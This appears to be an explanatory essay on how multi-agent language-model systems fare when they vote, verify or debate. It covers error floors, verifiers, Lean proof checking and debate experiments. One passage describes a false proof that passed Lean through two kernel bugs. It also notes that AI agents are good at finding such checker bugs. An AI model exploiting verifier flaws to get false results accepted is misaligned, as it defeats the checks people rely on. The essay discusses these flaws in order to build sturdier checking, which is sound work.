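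With infinitely many agents, individual luck cancels out. Half of the agents score above √ρ *W* and half below, so most of them are wrong exactly when √ρ *W* is above the cutoff. The chance of drawing a question that difficult is the error floor:

$$\text{floor} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

| One agent's error rate | Floor at ρ = 0.3 | Floor at ρ = 0.6 | Floor at ρ = 0.9 |
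|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.96% | 4.9% | 8.8% |
| 1% | 0.0011% | 0.13% | 0.71% |
| 0.1% | under 0.00001% | 0.0033% | 0.056% |

The middle column is the most realistic, since Li and Hai estimate ρ at about 0.6 between open models from different families. At that value, voting among infinitely many agents that are each wrong 10% of the time only halves the error rate. More accurate agents gain much more from voting, but even an infinite panel would reach an error rate of 1 in 100,000 only if each agent were wrong no more than about once in 2,100 questions.

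The weight ρ in this formula is easy to confuse with the correlation *r* between errors, which is much smaller than ρ when errors are rare. For agents with a 1% error rate and ρ = 0.6, *r* is about 0.18. Using 0.18 in place of ρ would give a floor of 1 in 50 million instead of 1 in 750.

### What the formula assumes about rare questions

Researchers estimate ρ from how often pairs of agents fail together. But the error floor depends on the rare questions that mislead most of the panel, and the model estimates how common those questions are by assuming that difficulty follows a bell curve.

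Suppose each agent is wrong on 1% of questions and any two are wrong together on 0.19%. The Gaussian model fits these figures with ρ = 0.6 and gives a floor of 0.13%. But the figures fit equally well if agents fail 19% of the time on about 5.3% of questions and never fail on the rest. A large enough panel would then get every question right. The figures also fit if agents fail slightly more than half the time on 0.73% of questions, with their other errors spread thinly over the rest. The floor is then 0.73%, so voting removes only about a quarter of the errors.

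There is some evidence for the bell curve. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, fitted it to the errors of twelve language models on 8,366 true-or-false medical questions. They used only the error rates of single models and pairs, but the curve also came close to predicting how often larger groups failed together. Even the best of the twelve was wrong about 17% of the time, though, so the study tested common mistakes and can't show whether the curve is right about mistakes that mislead a whole panel once in 10,000 questions.

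### Correlation alone doesn't create a floor

Supporters of voting have a good reply, which is that correlated errors don't have to produce a floor at all. Aksu proves this in a theorem about shared causes. Let *S* stand for everything the agents have in common on a question, including the question itself, and let *p*(*S*) be the chance that an agent is right given all of that. Once *S* is fixed, the votes are independent. As the panel grows, the share of right votes settles at *p*(*S*), and the majority is right if that share is above one half. Therefore

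$$\lim_{n\to\infty} P(\text{majority wrong}) = P\!\left(p(S) < \tfrac12\right)$$

as long as *p*(*S*) is never exactly one half. The floor is the share of questions on which a typical agent is more likely to be wrong than right. (With more than two possible answers, it is the share on which some wrong answer is more popular than the right one.) Eckhardt and Lee had derived the same limit for software, with exact ties counted as wrong half the time.

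A small change to the earlier example shows how much depends on the one-half line. Agents again fail only on the hardest 2% of questions, but their chance of failing on each of those varies:

| Chance of failing on a hard question | One agent's error rate | Correlation *r* | Vote among 101 agents | Error floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.9% | 0.45 | 0.31% | 0 |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.49 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
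| 55% | 1.1% | 0.54 | 1.7% | 2.0% |

All three panels have an effective number of votes of about two. Yet adding agents removes every error in the first, leaves the error rate unchanged in the second and nearly doubles it in the third. In the Gaussian model, the error rate has a floor whenever ρ is above zero. This is because a bell curve has no endpoint, so it always includes some questions hard enough to mislead most of the panel, but a real set of questions may not include any.

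The reply is correct, but relying on it can require many agents. If each agent has a 45% chance of failing on each hard question, it takes about a thousand agents to bring the error rate down to 1 in 70,000. A designer also can't assume that adding agents does no harm, since Eckhardt and Lee constructed a case in which the system failed least often with seven versions and more often with any more than that.

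The lowest error rate that voting can reach also depends on which models vote. Suppose three models each always fail on a different 10% of questions. Sampling one of them a thousand times leaves the error rate at 10%, but a vote with one answer from each model is always right. If all three fail on the same 10%, combining them doesn't lower the error rate.

### Why small steps can escape the floor

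The theorem explains how MAKER could make a million moves without a mistake even though its errors were correlated. The right answer was the most likely one on every step that anyone examined closely. In Checkers Jumping, however, the right answer had a probability below one half on a few moves.

Splitting a task can remove a floor on the error rate by replacing one hard question with several easier ones. Suppose agents decide whether a dose is safe in three steps and get each step right 74% of the time. They get all three right only about 40% of the time. If any slip leads them to call an unsafe dose safe, a large vote on the final verdict will almost certainly be wrong. Holding a large vote on each step instead will almost certainly give the right answer. Splitting the task doesn't help with a step that most agents get wrong, such as reading a weight that the chart labels with the wrong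 unit.

### Why cleverer weighting doesn't remove the floor

Turkmen and colleagues prove that no voting rule can get below the majority vote's error floor in the Gaussian model if all agents are equally accurate and equally correlated. The best possible rule uses the probability of every pattern of errors to choose the answer that is more likely given all the votes. With infinitely many agents, its error rate is exactly the same as a simple majority's.

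Shared mistakes limit any vote because, when agents are equally good, their votes show only how many chose each answer. Suppose 70% of a huge panel calls a dose safe. The dose may be safe and the question hard enough to mislead 30% of the agents, or it may be unsafe and the question misled 70% of them. The votes are the same in both cases. The best rule picks the more likely explanation, that the majority is right, so it gives the wrong answer whenever the majority is wrong.

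Li and Hai extend the result to panels that approve or reject proposals and whose error correlations differ in strength between good and bad proposals. No rule based only on the votes can bring the error rate to zero there either, but the best rule may no longer be majority vote. Under the best rule, near-unanimous approval can even count against a proposal. For example, if 100 agents each independently approve a correct dose 80% of the time, they will almost never all approve a correct dose. If 1 wrong dose in 1,000 gets approval from all 100, unanimous approval is strong evidence that the dose is wrong.

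Weighting and selection can still help when agents differ, but the gains may be small. On the medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues chose five models by how much information each added to those already chosen. The combined answers were wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best model's 90.5%.

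These results don't limit a system that uses more than the agents' votes. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that reads the agents' reasoning, finds where it diverges, and has another model judge which branch has better support. They tested it with small open models on school mathematics problems that a majority vote got wrong but at least one agent got right. The system recovered the right answer on 65% of them.

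## The view that answers must be checked, not counted

Supporters of this view think a panel of agents needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, because votes only show which answer is popular. Suppose eleven agents each have a 30% chance of getting a dose right, their errors are independent, and all the wrong ones give the same wrong dose. A majority vote is right only 8% of the time. But at least one agent is right 98% of the time, so a perfect verifier would cut the error rate to 2%.

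*DIANOIA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. If a system picks one of its agents' answers, then

$$\text{accuracy} = P(\text{at least one is right}) \times P(\text{system picks a right one} \mid \text{at least one is right})$$

Adding agents can only raise the first factor. The second depends on how the system chooses an answer, and in this example voting lowers it to 8%.

### Voting without a verifier

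Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested how much voting helps when there is no way to check the answers. They gave five open models, ranging from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, four sets of questions with two possible answers each. The sets were 100 factual questions, 100 common-sense questions, 100 forecasts of events after the models' training data ended, and 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts. Each model answered each question 25 times at each of two temperatures. A panel of all five models had 125 votes.

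They compared five ways of choosing an answer:

- the majority vote
- the answer that came with the highest stated confidence
- a vote weighted by confidence
- a vote weighted by how popular each agent expected its answer to be
- the "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the answer that gets more votes than the agents predicted

The last rule can pick the right answer even when only a minority knows it. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% say yes while the 20% who know it isn't say no. The first group expects 95% of people to say yes, and the second expects 80%, so the average prediction is 92%. Only 80% say yes, which makes "no" more popular than predicted, so the rule selects "no".

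No rule was consistently better than a single answer. These are the results for one answer and for a majority of 25 at the higher temperature:

| Model | Factual questions | Humanity's Last Exam | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.1% → 61.0% | 27.3% → 28.7% | 52.6% → 53.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.0% → 79.9% | 10.1% → 11.7% | 50.1% → 49.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.1% → 80.0% | 11.7% → 8.7% | 49.3% → 45.4% |
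| Qwen3 32B | 74.8% → 77.0% | 28.2% → 25.1% | 49.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.9% → 69.9% | 21.4% → 20.2% | 51.8% → 52.1% |

With 100 questions, the margin of error is up to about 10 percentage points, so a gain of a few points could have gone undetected, but an error rate close to zero would have been clear.

Some of these results are weaker evidence against voting than they look. The models knew nothing about the events they had to forecast, so a vote had no knowledge to draw on. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam had removed questions that leading models of the time answered correctly, which helps explain why the models tested here did worse than a coin toss. They were right less than 30% of the time, and at that accuracy reversing almost any answer works well. This helps explain why, as Denisov-Blanch and colleagues note, doing the opposite of the surprisingly popular rule would have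 been right 80% of the time on this test.

On the common-sense set, gpt-oss-120b's single answers were right 65.0% of the time, but its majority answers were right only 41.2% of the time. If both figures are correct, at least 40% of the votes must have been right on the questions the majority missed. With votes that close, repeating the vote should often change the most common answer, yet changing the temperature did so in only 1.5% of cases. The drop may therefore come from the scoring rather than the voting.

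Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether models agree only because they have learned the same facts. They gave models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to pick A, B, C or D for each, although no answer was right. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected from each model's general preference for certain letters and 1 is perfect agreement. Some pairs of models reached 0.35. This suggests that models also share habits unrelated to facts, although the test can't measure how often those habits cause mistakes on real questions.

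Questions with two answers, which Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call the most favourable setting for voting, are in one way the least favourable, because every wrong vote goes to the same answer. The test's prompts also asked for the answer alone, whereas the method of Wang and colleagues depends on different chains of reasoning reaching the same result. The paper is good evidence that voting can't supply knowledge the models lack, but it doesn't refute voting on worked problems or on MAKER's small steps.

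The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a new title, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, and a more cautious summary. The February abstract says that extra samples "cannot" make answers more truthful in these areas, while the new summary says they usually don't. The new summary also suggests using agreement among models as a sign that a question needs extra checking.

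### How often an approved answer is wrong

Most verifiers make mistakes too. Let *p* be the chance that an agent's answer is right, *t* the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer, and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The system keeps sampling until the verifier accepts something. On each try, the verifier accepts a right answer with probability *pt* and a wrong answer with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. Otherwise the system tries again with the same chances as before. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore

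$$\frac{(1-p)f}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

The number of tries doesn't appear in the formula, so more sampling can't lower this error rate. With a verifier that accepts 95% of right answers, the results are:

| Agent is right | Wrong share of accepted answers, if *f* is 1% | Largest *f* for an error rate of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 0.12% | 1 in 11,700 |
| 50% | 1.0% | 1 in 105,000 |
| 10% | 8.7% | 1 in 950,000 |
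| 1% | 51% | 1 in 10 million |

The same verifier is quite good with a good agent but almost useless with a bad one, because a bad agent produces many more wrong answers for it to catch.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan made this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2026), first circulated in 2024. They studied two sets of short programming problems whose tests cover only some of the ways a program can fail. A model's accuracy on a single attempt was closely related to how often its wrong programs passed. They concluded that no number of retries would let a weak model match one attempt by a sufficiently strong model. Liu and colleagues later extended the argument to tasks with many steps, where each accepted mistake affects the steps after it.

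Stroebl and colleagues also found that the best number of tries was often below ten. The formula alone can't explain this, because it assumes the same *p* throughout, while some questions are much harder than others. Suppose a chart is so misleading that every agent gets the dose wrong, and the verifier accepts 1% of wrong doses. The chance that the hospital accepts a wrong dose is 1% after one try, about 10% after ten different wrong doses, and about 63% after a hundred, so a run of rejections is a reason to stop and call the pharmacist.

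Rejecting right answers can also raise the error rate, because the formula depends on the ratio *f*/*t*. If an agent is right half the time and *f* stays at 1%, lowering *t* from 95% to 10% raises the wrong share of accepted answers from 1% to 9%. The system discards most of the right answers and keeps sampling, which gives wrong answers more chances to be accepted.

Using several verifiers can help. If two verifiers each accept 1% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, only 1 wrong answer in 10,000 gets past both. But verifiers can make the same mistakes, just as voters can. In the DIANOIA system, going from one model reviewer to three raised accuracy on programming problems only from 84.6% to 85.8% and used about 2.6 times as many tokens.

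### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker is the strongest verifier available. In Lean, the system behind the best-known AI proofs of 2026, a mathematician or a model writes a theorem and its proof as computer code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. It rejects the proof if even one step among millions is invalid. Agents can therefore make any number of mistakes while writing a proof without the kernel accepting an invalid one.

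The guarantee covers only the formal statement. If someone enters a child's weight of 44 pounds as 44 kilograms, a proof checker will still confirm that 10 milligrams per kilogram comes to 440 milligrams, because it can't detect the wrong unit. This kind of mismatch between the formal statement and what people meant is a specification error.

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Lean blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. A Lean version stated for all natural numbers looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false statement as well-formed, although it would reject any proof of it. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one would be more dangerous, because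 Lean could accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

Buzzard also looked at 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed it did.

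How hard it is to check a statement depends on the definitions behind it. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of code define the terms in the theorem's statement, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the hardest of those definitions. Buzzard argues that the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, because a badly wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

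### How mathematicians checked the AI proofs of 2026

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code. It came without a paper that people could read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

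Mathematicians and programmers confirmed the proof within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did it:

1. They used a statement of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully reviewed it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code on their own machines and got the same proof file.
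3. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. They worked on an exported copy, so any malicious code in the original couldn't interfere.

People could be confident so quickly because they only had to read a short statement and its definitions, not follow the argument. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page, human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis in ordinary mathematical prose. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

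The Lean check gives no assurance about a written proof that comes with the code, which is the argument people actually read. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI put its full result into Lean. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. The mismatch doesn't undermine the theorem, because any valid Lean proof of the right statement establishes it.

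Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can reliably resolve every ambiguity when it translates mathematical prose into code. A hospital or bank that wanted to use a proof checker would face the same difficulty, since clinical guidelines and tax laws are also written in prose, usually less precise than that of mathematics.

### Bugs in the checkers

A proof checker is a program, so it can contain mistakes. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a simple sequence of numbers. The proof was wrong, but the Lean kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in another language.

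According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the proof exploited two unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to check one part of a definition. A second checker, nanoda, checked that part but missed a different fault in it. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, but the proof passed a week-old version that lacked the fix. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the design, much as programmers can share a mistake in N-version programming.

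Paulson (2026), who works on a rival system, doubts in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that independent checkers are worth the trouble. Paulson knows of no case in which one caught a false proof that had got past the main kernel, and compares them to a spare car that breaks down along with the first. De Moura, who created Lean, replies that the false proof needed two different bugs, so a second checker makes it harder for one to get through. De Moura's argument is better, but it applies only to people who keep their checkers up to date.

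*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a stronger safeguard that Lean's developers have since added. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote a new checker, con-leche, and proved that it can never accept a false theorem, as long as standard set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but a fault in the software that runs it could still cause errors. The developers therefore made a second version, con-ron, in another programming language. Alpöge's proof passed both checkers.

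In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, still thought the risk serious enough to act on because AI models had become very good at finding such bugs. For a theorem with a short, familiar statement, the remaining risk of a false acceptance is now tiny.

### Program tests, documents and model judges

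Most high-stakes questions have no formal proof, so a system has to use weaker verifiers. Running a program on test cases is the next best option, but it gives an objective result only for the cases someone thought to include. All 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had passed 200 random tests, but 21 of them still failed at least one case when run on a million.

A system can also compare an answer with a document, such as a drug handbook. This would catch the 440-milligram dose if the handbook gives a lower maximum. But a document can be out of date or apply to a different kind of patient, and deciding whether a passage supports an answer takes judgement. If the agents used the same document to produce the answer, checking against it again adds very little.

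A model that judges answers is usually the weakest kind of verifier, because it may have the same gaps in knowledge as the model that wrote them. Many systems still depend on one because it is the only kind that can assess almost any answer.

### When models judge proofs

Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *VIVA LA VIDA*, tested model judges on the open problem of how much of a two-way conversation an adversary can erase before the message is lost. Mathematicians know the limit lies between three fifths and two thirds. Agents searched for the exact value for 186 hours, at a cost of $5,694. They wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, so proof-checking software could not verify them. Instead, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 judged each finished attempt, and all three had to approve it.

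None of the twelve attempts that reached the judges passed. But in ten of them, the Claude judge had returned an error or an answer the system couldn't read. The system recorded these as rejections, so even a perfect proof would have failed. The researchers had no warning, because the records looked just like those of a proof that all three judges had rejected.

By the formula above, random faults of this kind don't make accepted answers less accurate, because they block right and wrong answers equally. But they can stop a system from accepting any answer. Xu and colleagues suggest recording a failure to judge separately from a rejection and reporting it immediately.

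In three of the twelve cases, the Gemini judge approved a claimed solution that the GPT judge rejected. Gemini rated one of them "mathematically rigorous, complete". With Gemini as the only judge, the system would have announced all three as solutions. No expert has checked these three attempts, and twelve cases are too few to estimate an error rate. The experiment also can't show whether a second opinion from the same model would have worked as well as one from a different model.

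The judges' criticisms caused another problem. The system saved useful results in a library for later agents, some of them taken from reviews of failed proofs. One review pointed out that an equation gave 4/9, not the 5/8 in the proof. The system stored this as an established result, without saying that it came from a rejected argument. Of the 93 results added to the library, 24 came from such reviews, and about 12% of the library's replies to agents cited at least one of those 24. Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether this led to further mistakes.

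### Checking the point where agents disagree

A judge's task may be easier if it only has to settle one disagreement. Yang and colleagues' auditing system uses this idea, and it can pick a minority answer over a majority. It splits each agent's reasoning into short steps and builds a tree by merging steps that mean the same thing. Wherever the tree forks, a model reads the shared reasoning up to that point and the next few steps on each branch, then picks a branch.

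Suppose five agents all find the number 44 in the chart. Three treat it as kilograms, and two convert it from pounds. The auditor only has to decide which unit the chart uses, instead of rereading five full answers.

Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on pairs of right and wrong branches so that it wouldn't simply follow the larger group. On school mathematics problems, the auditor recovered 65% of the right answers that a majority vote missed, while a model that judged the full solutions recovered 7%. The auditor also used about 45% fewer tokens.

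However, when the majority was right, the auditor still overruled it on 2.7% of the school problems and 8.3% of the harder competition problems. Those rates would seriously harm a system that is already accurate. If the majority is right on 990 of 1,000 problems and a minority is right on the other 10, an auditor with the school-problem rates would fix 6 or 7 errors and introduce 27. The auditor helps only if the minority is right in more than about 4% of such cases.

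The measured gains shrank in the same way. Auditing improved a weak model's accuracy on the school problems by 3 or 4 percentage points, but the gain was less than one point for a stronger model that already got about 93% right. The auditor also can't help when every agent makes the same mistake, because then there is no fork to examine.

### Which answers to check

Good checks can be expensive, especially when a person does them. One way to save money is to check only the answers on which agents disagree. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculate when this works.

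The calculation uses nine agents that choose between two answers. Each is normally wrong 20% of the time. In 10% of cases, something such as a false record misleads them all, and each is wrong 80% of the time. When the system runs a check, the verifier's answer replaces the majority's, and the verifier is wrong 2% of the time. Without checks, the error rate is 11.6%. Checking every vote of 6 to 3 or closer, which is about a quarter of all cases, reduces it to 7.9%. Checking the same number of cases at random reduces it only to 9.1%.

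If the false record misleads each agent 90% of the time, checking close votes becomes worse than checking at random, with an error rate of 10.0% rather than 9.4%. The agents are unanimously right in 0.9 × 0.8⁹ = 12.1% of cases and unanimously wrong in 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 3.9%, so almost a quarter of unanimous answers are wrong. Checking unanimous answers first lowers the error rate to 6.7% with the same number of checks.

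Krishnamaneni and Kurni chose these rates for illustration, so the results don't show how often real panels are unanimous and wrong. To find out, a hospital would have to check a sample of its own cases, including unanimous ones. It could also log which documents each agent used, since nine agents that relied on the same document provide much less evidence than nine that used different ones.

The verifier also needs its own source of information. A pharmacist who checks a dose against the same misprinted chart used to prescribe it will approve the wrong dose. In the first version of the calculation, if whatever misleads the agents always misleads the verifier too, checking every case gives an error rate of 11.8%, slightly worse than not checking at all.

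## The view that models should discuss and criticise answers

Models that discuss their answers can correct a mistake even when most of them have made it. If three of five agents misread a child's weight of 44 pounds as 44 kilograms, a majority vote selects their wrong dose of 440 milligrams. In a debate, one of the other two can point out the unit on the child's chart, and the three can correct their answers.

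Debate could therefore correct mistakes that most agents make, which voting cannot. This works only if right arguments persuade agents more often than wrong ones do.

### How a debate runs

Du and colleagues introduced the standard procedure in 2023. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, describe its steps:

1. Each agent answers the question on its own.
2. Each agent reads the other agents' answers and reasoning from the previous round, then keeps or revises its own answer.
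3. After a fixed number of rounds, a majority vote picks one of the final answers.

Debate designs differ in which agents read which answers. In a sparse debate, each agent reads only some of the other agents' answers. In a centralised debate, a single agent reads all the answers and writes the new one.

Du and colleagues reported that debate made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more accurate than a single agent on arithmetic, factual questions and biographies. But three agents debating for three rounds produce nine answers and finish with a vote, so a comparison with one agent can't show whether the gain came from the discussion or from the extra answers.

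### The martingale argument

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that the gain comes from the extra answers. In their model, each agent acts as if it had an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. It answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. After each round, it adds one ball of the matching colour for every answer it has read, including its own.

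Say that each of five agents starts with 6 balls for 200 milligrams and 4 for 440, so each has a 60% chance of answering 200. On average, three of the five answers will be 200. Each urn will then hold an average of 9 balls for 200 out of 15, which is still 60%. In general, if an urn holds *S* balls, a share *p* of them are for the right answer, and the agent reads *m* answers from agents with the same beliefs, the expected new share is

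$$\frac{Sp+mp}{S+m}=p$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. A lucky first round raises the agents' confidence in the right answer and an unlucky one lowers it, but the two effects cancel out on average.

Debate can even make the final vote slightly less accurate, because all five agents have read the same five answers and so tend to be wrong at the same time. In this example, a majority of five is right 68.3% of the time before the debate and 67.5% after one round.

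The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. An agent that reads one correct explanation and one faulty one adds a ball for each. A supporter of debate would reject this assumption, because debate is meant to give more weight to good arguments.

Choi and colleagues tested the prediction by tracking the average accuracy of five agents from round to round. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, which fits their model, but it would also stay flat if good arguments corrected some answers while confusing ones spoiled about as many.

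Another experiment by Choi and colleagues suggests that agents do change right answers to wrong ones during debate. The researchers locked each agent's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, accuracy across seven benchmarks averaged 83%, compared with 71% for an ordinary debate. A real system can't do this, because it would need to know the right answer already. When they used the majority's answer as a stand-in for the right one, accuracy reached at most about 76%, no better than a plain vote.

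### Debate and voting on seven benchmarks

The seven benchmarks covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common sense, and judging which of two replies people prefer. Choi and colleagues ran nine versions of debate among five agents and compared them with a vote among five agents that hadn't debated. The table gives average accuracy:

| Model | One agent | Best version of debate | Vote without debate |
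|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Debate did worse than voting even though it used more computation. But for Qwen, almost all of the gap came from arithmetic, where voting was right 99% of the time and debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. For Llama, voting was still ahead with arithmetic excluded, averaging 69.7% to debate's 67.4%.

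Still, the arithmetic result shows that discussion can make answers worse. A single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time, more often than a panel whose agents read each other's work.

### Comparisons with equal computation

Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with voting, using nine answers per problem for each method. They tested 23 open models, from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters, on 100 problems per task. Three agents debated for three rounds, while the vote was among nine independent answers from the same model.

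| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Only the difference on common-sense questions was larger than chance would explain. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because agents read the growing transcript every round.

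Ferreira and colleagues noticed that some transcripts had grown longer than the models could read, and that the software had cut them off without warning. Debate looked 1.8 percentage points worse than voting before they fixed this, and about equal afterwards. Earlier experiments that didn't check for the same fault may have underrated debate.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies of multi-agent systems, including the one by Choi and colleagues. The multi-agent system beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that also had a result for repeated sampling, but in 53 of these it did not beat repeated sampling. Across all comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched budget, the multi-agent systems were 4.2 percentage points less accurate on average. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so they aren't a fair sample of the field.

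Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new test that gave debate and voting equal numbers of tokens. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 hard academic questions for three rounds and got 56.7% right, while voting got 58.1%. Given the margin of error, debate could still be better than voting by up to about 3.5 points, but not by more.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, asked whether agents need to read one another's work at all. They used ten agents at a time, all copies of one model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one condition, the agents debated for three rounds. In another, each agent revised its own answer for three rounds without seeing anyone else's, and the agents then voted. Debate was less accurate in all six combinations of model and test, by between 1.7 and 27.6 points, and used more than twice as many tokens. (The differences for one of the three models,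 Llama, were small enough to be chance.)

In a third condition, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. On 1,017 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B was right 63.2% of the time after reading this irrelevant reasoning and 58.8% after reading relevant reasoning. This counts against the idea that good arguments persuade. But the system cut each explanation to about 140 tokens, so agents couldn't check the steps that were removed, and a debate with full explanations might have gone better.

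All three comparisons used fairly small models that made many mistakes. Ferreira and colleagues chose such models because the strongest ones leave little room for improvement on common benchmarks. The results therefore don't show whether debate could reduce an error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

### Repairing answers and spoiling them

A simple calculation in *PACE* shows what that would require. Let *r* be the chance that an agent with a wrong answer corrects it in a given round, and *v* the chance that an agent with a right answer abandons it. If both stay constant, an agent's error rate moves towards

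$$\frac{v}{r+v}$$

however accurate the agent was at the start. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's mathematics test, Qwen agents corrected 18.8% of wrong answers per round and abandoned 6.9% of right ones. Those rates lead to an error rate of 27%. Debate would help an agent that is wrong more often than that and harm one that is wrong less often.

Agents that correct 20% of wrong answers can reach an error rate of 1 in 10,000 only if they abandon no more than about 1 in 50,000 right answers. These figures are rough because real agents probably hold on to easy answers more firmly than hard ones. But a very accurate panel has far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, so even a small chance of abandoning a right answer has a large effect on its error rate.

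Ferreira and colleagues found that debate corrected more answers than it harmed in all their comparisons. When most agents started with a wrong answer, teams of different models overturned it 63.7% of the time, and teams of identical models 42.9% of the time. Nearly all the benefit came when the agents first read one another's answers. Accuracy in ten mixed teams rose from 84.6% to 87.2% at that point and then stayed flat through the fifth round.

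Even so, mixed teams of three were right 88.4% of the time after a debate, while a vote among nine answers from the same models was right 89.4% of the time. A majority of three is often wrong by chance, and six more independent answers probably fix many of the errors that debate corrects.

Giving copies of one model different personalities is an easier way to vary a team, but the evidence for it is mixed. Ferreira and colleagues tried unusual personalities, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.9%. Choi and colleagues assigned relevant professions, such as doctor and psychologist for medical questions, and debate reached 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for a vote.

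It may be better to debate only some questions. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, compared a vote among three answers with a debate between two agents, followed by a moderator's verdict. They used 300 questions that required combining facts from several documents. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Three votes before the debate | Questions | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
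|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two against one | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16 | 2 |

The strongest point in debate's favour is the 17 unanimous mistakes it corrected in the first row, because a vote can't correct those. But debate also made 18 unanimous right answers wrong, and the votes gave no way to tell the two groups apart. Debating only when all three votes differed raised accuracy over the best single method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for a second model, though both gains could be chance.

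### When agents know different things

Discussion has a clearer purpose when agents start with different information. If one agent has the chart and another has the pharmacy's records, they can give each other new evidence about the dose. When every agent reads the same chart, discussion may help them use the evidence better, but it can't add to it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a general version of this limit.

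Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with 200 puzzles in which five agents chose among four candidates. Every agent saw four facts that favoured a wrong candidate and two of the six facts that favoured the right one. A vote among 30 answers picked the right candidate 1% of the time, and a debate did so 18% of the time.

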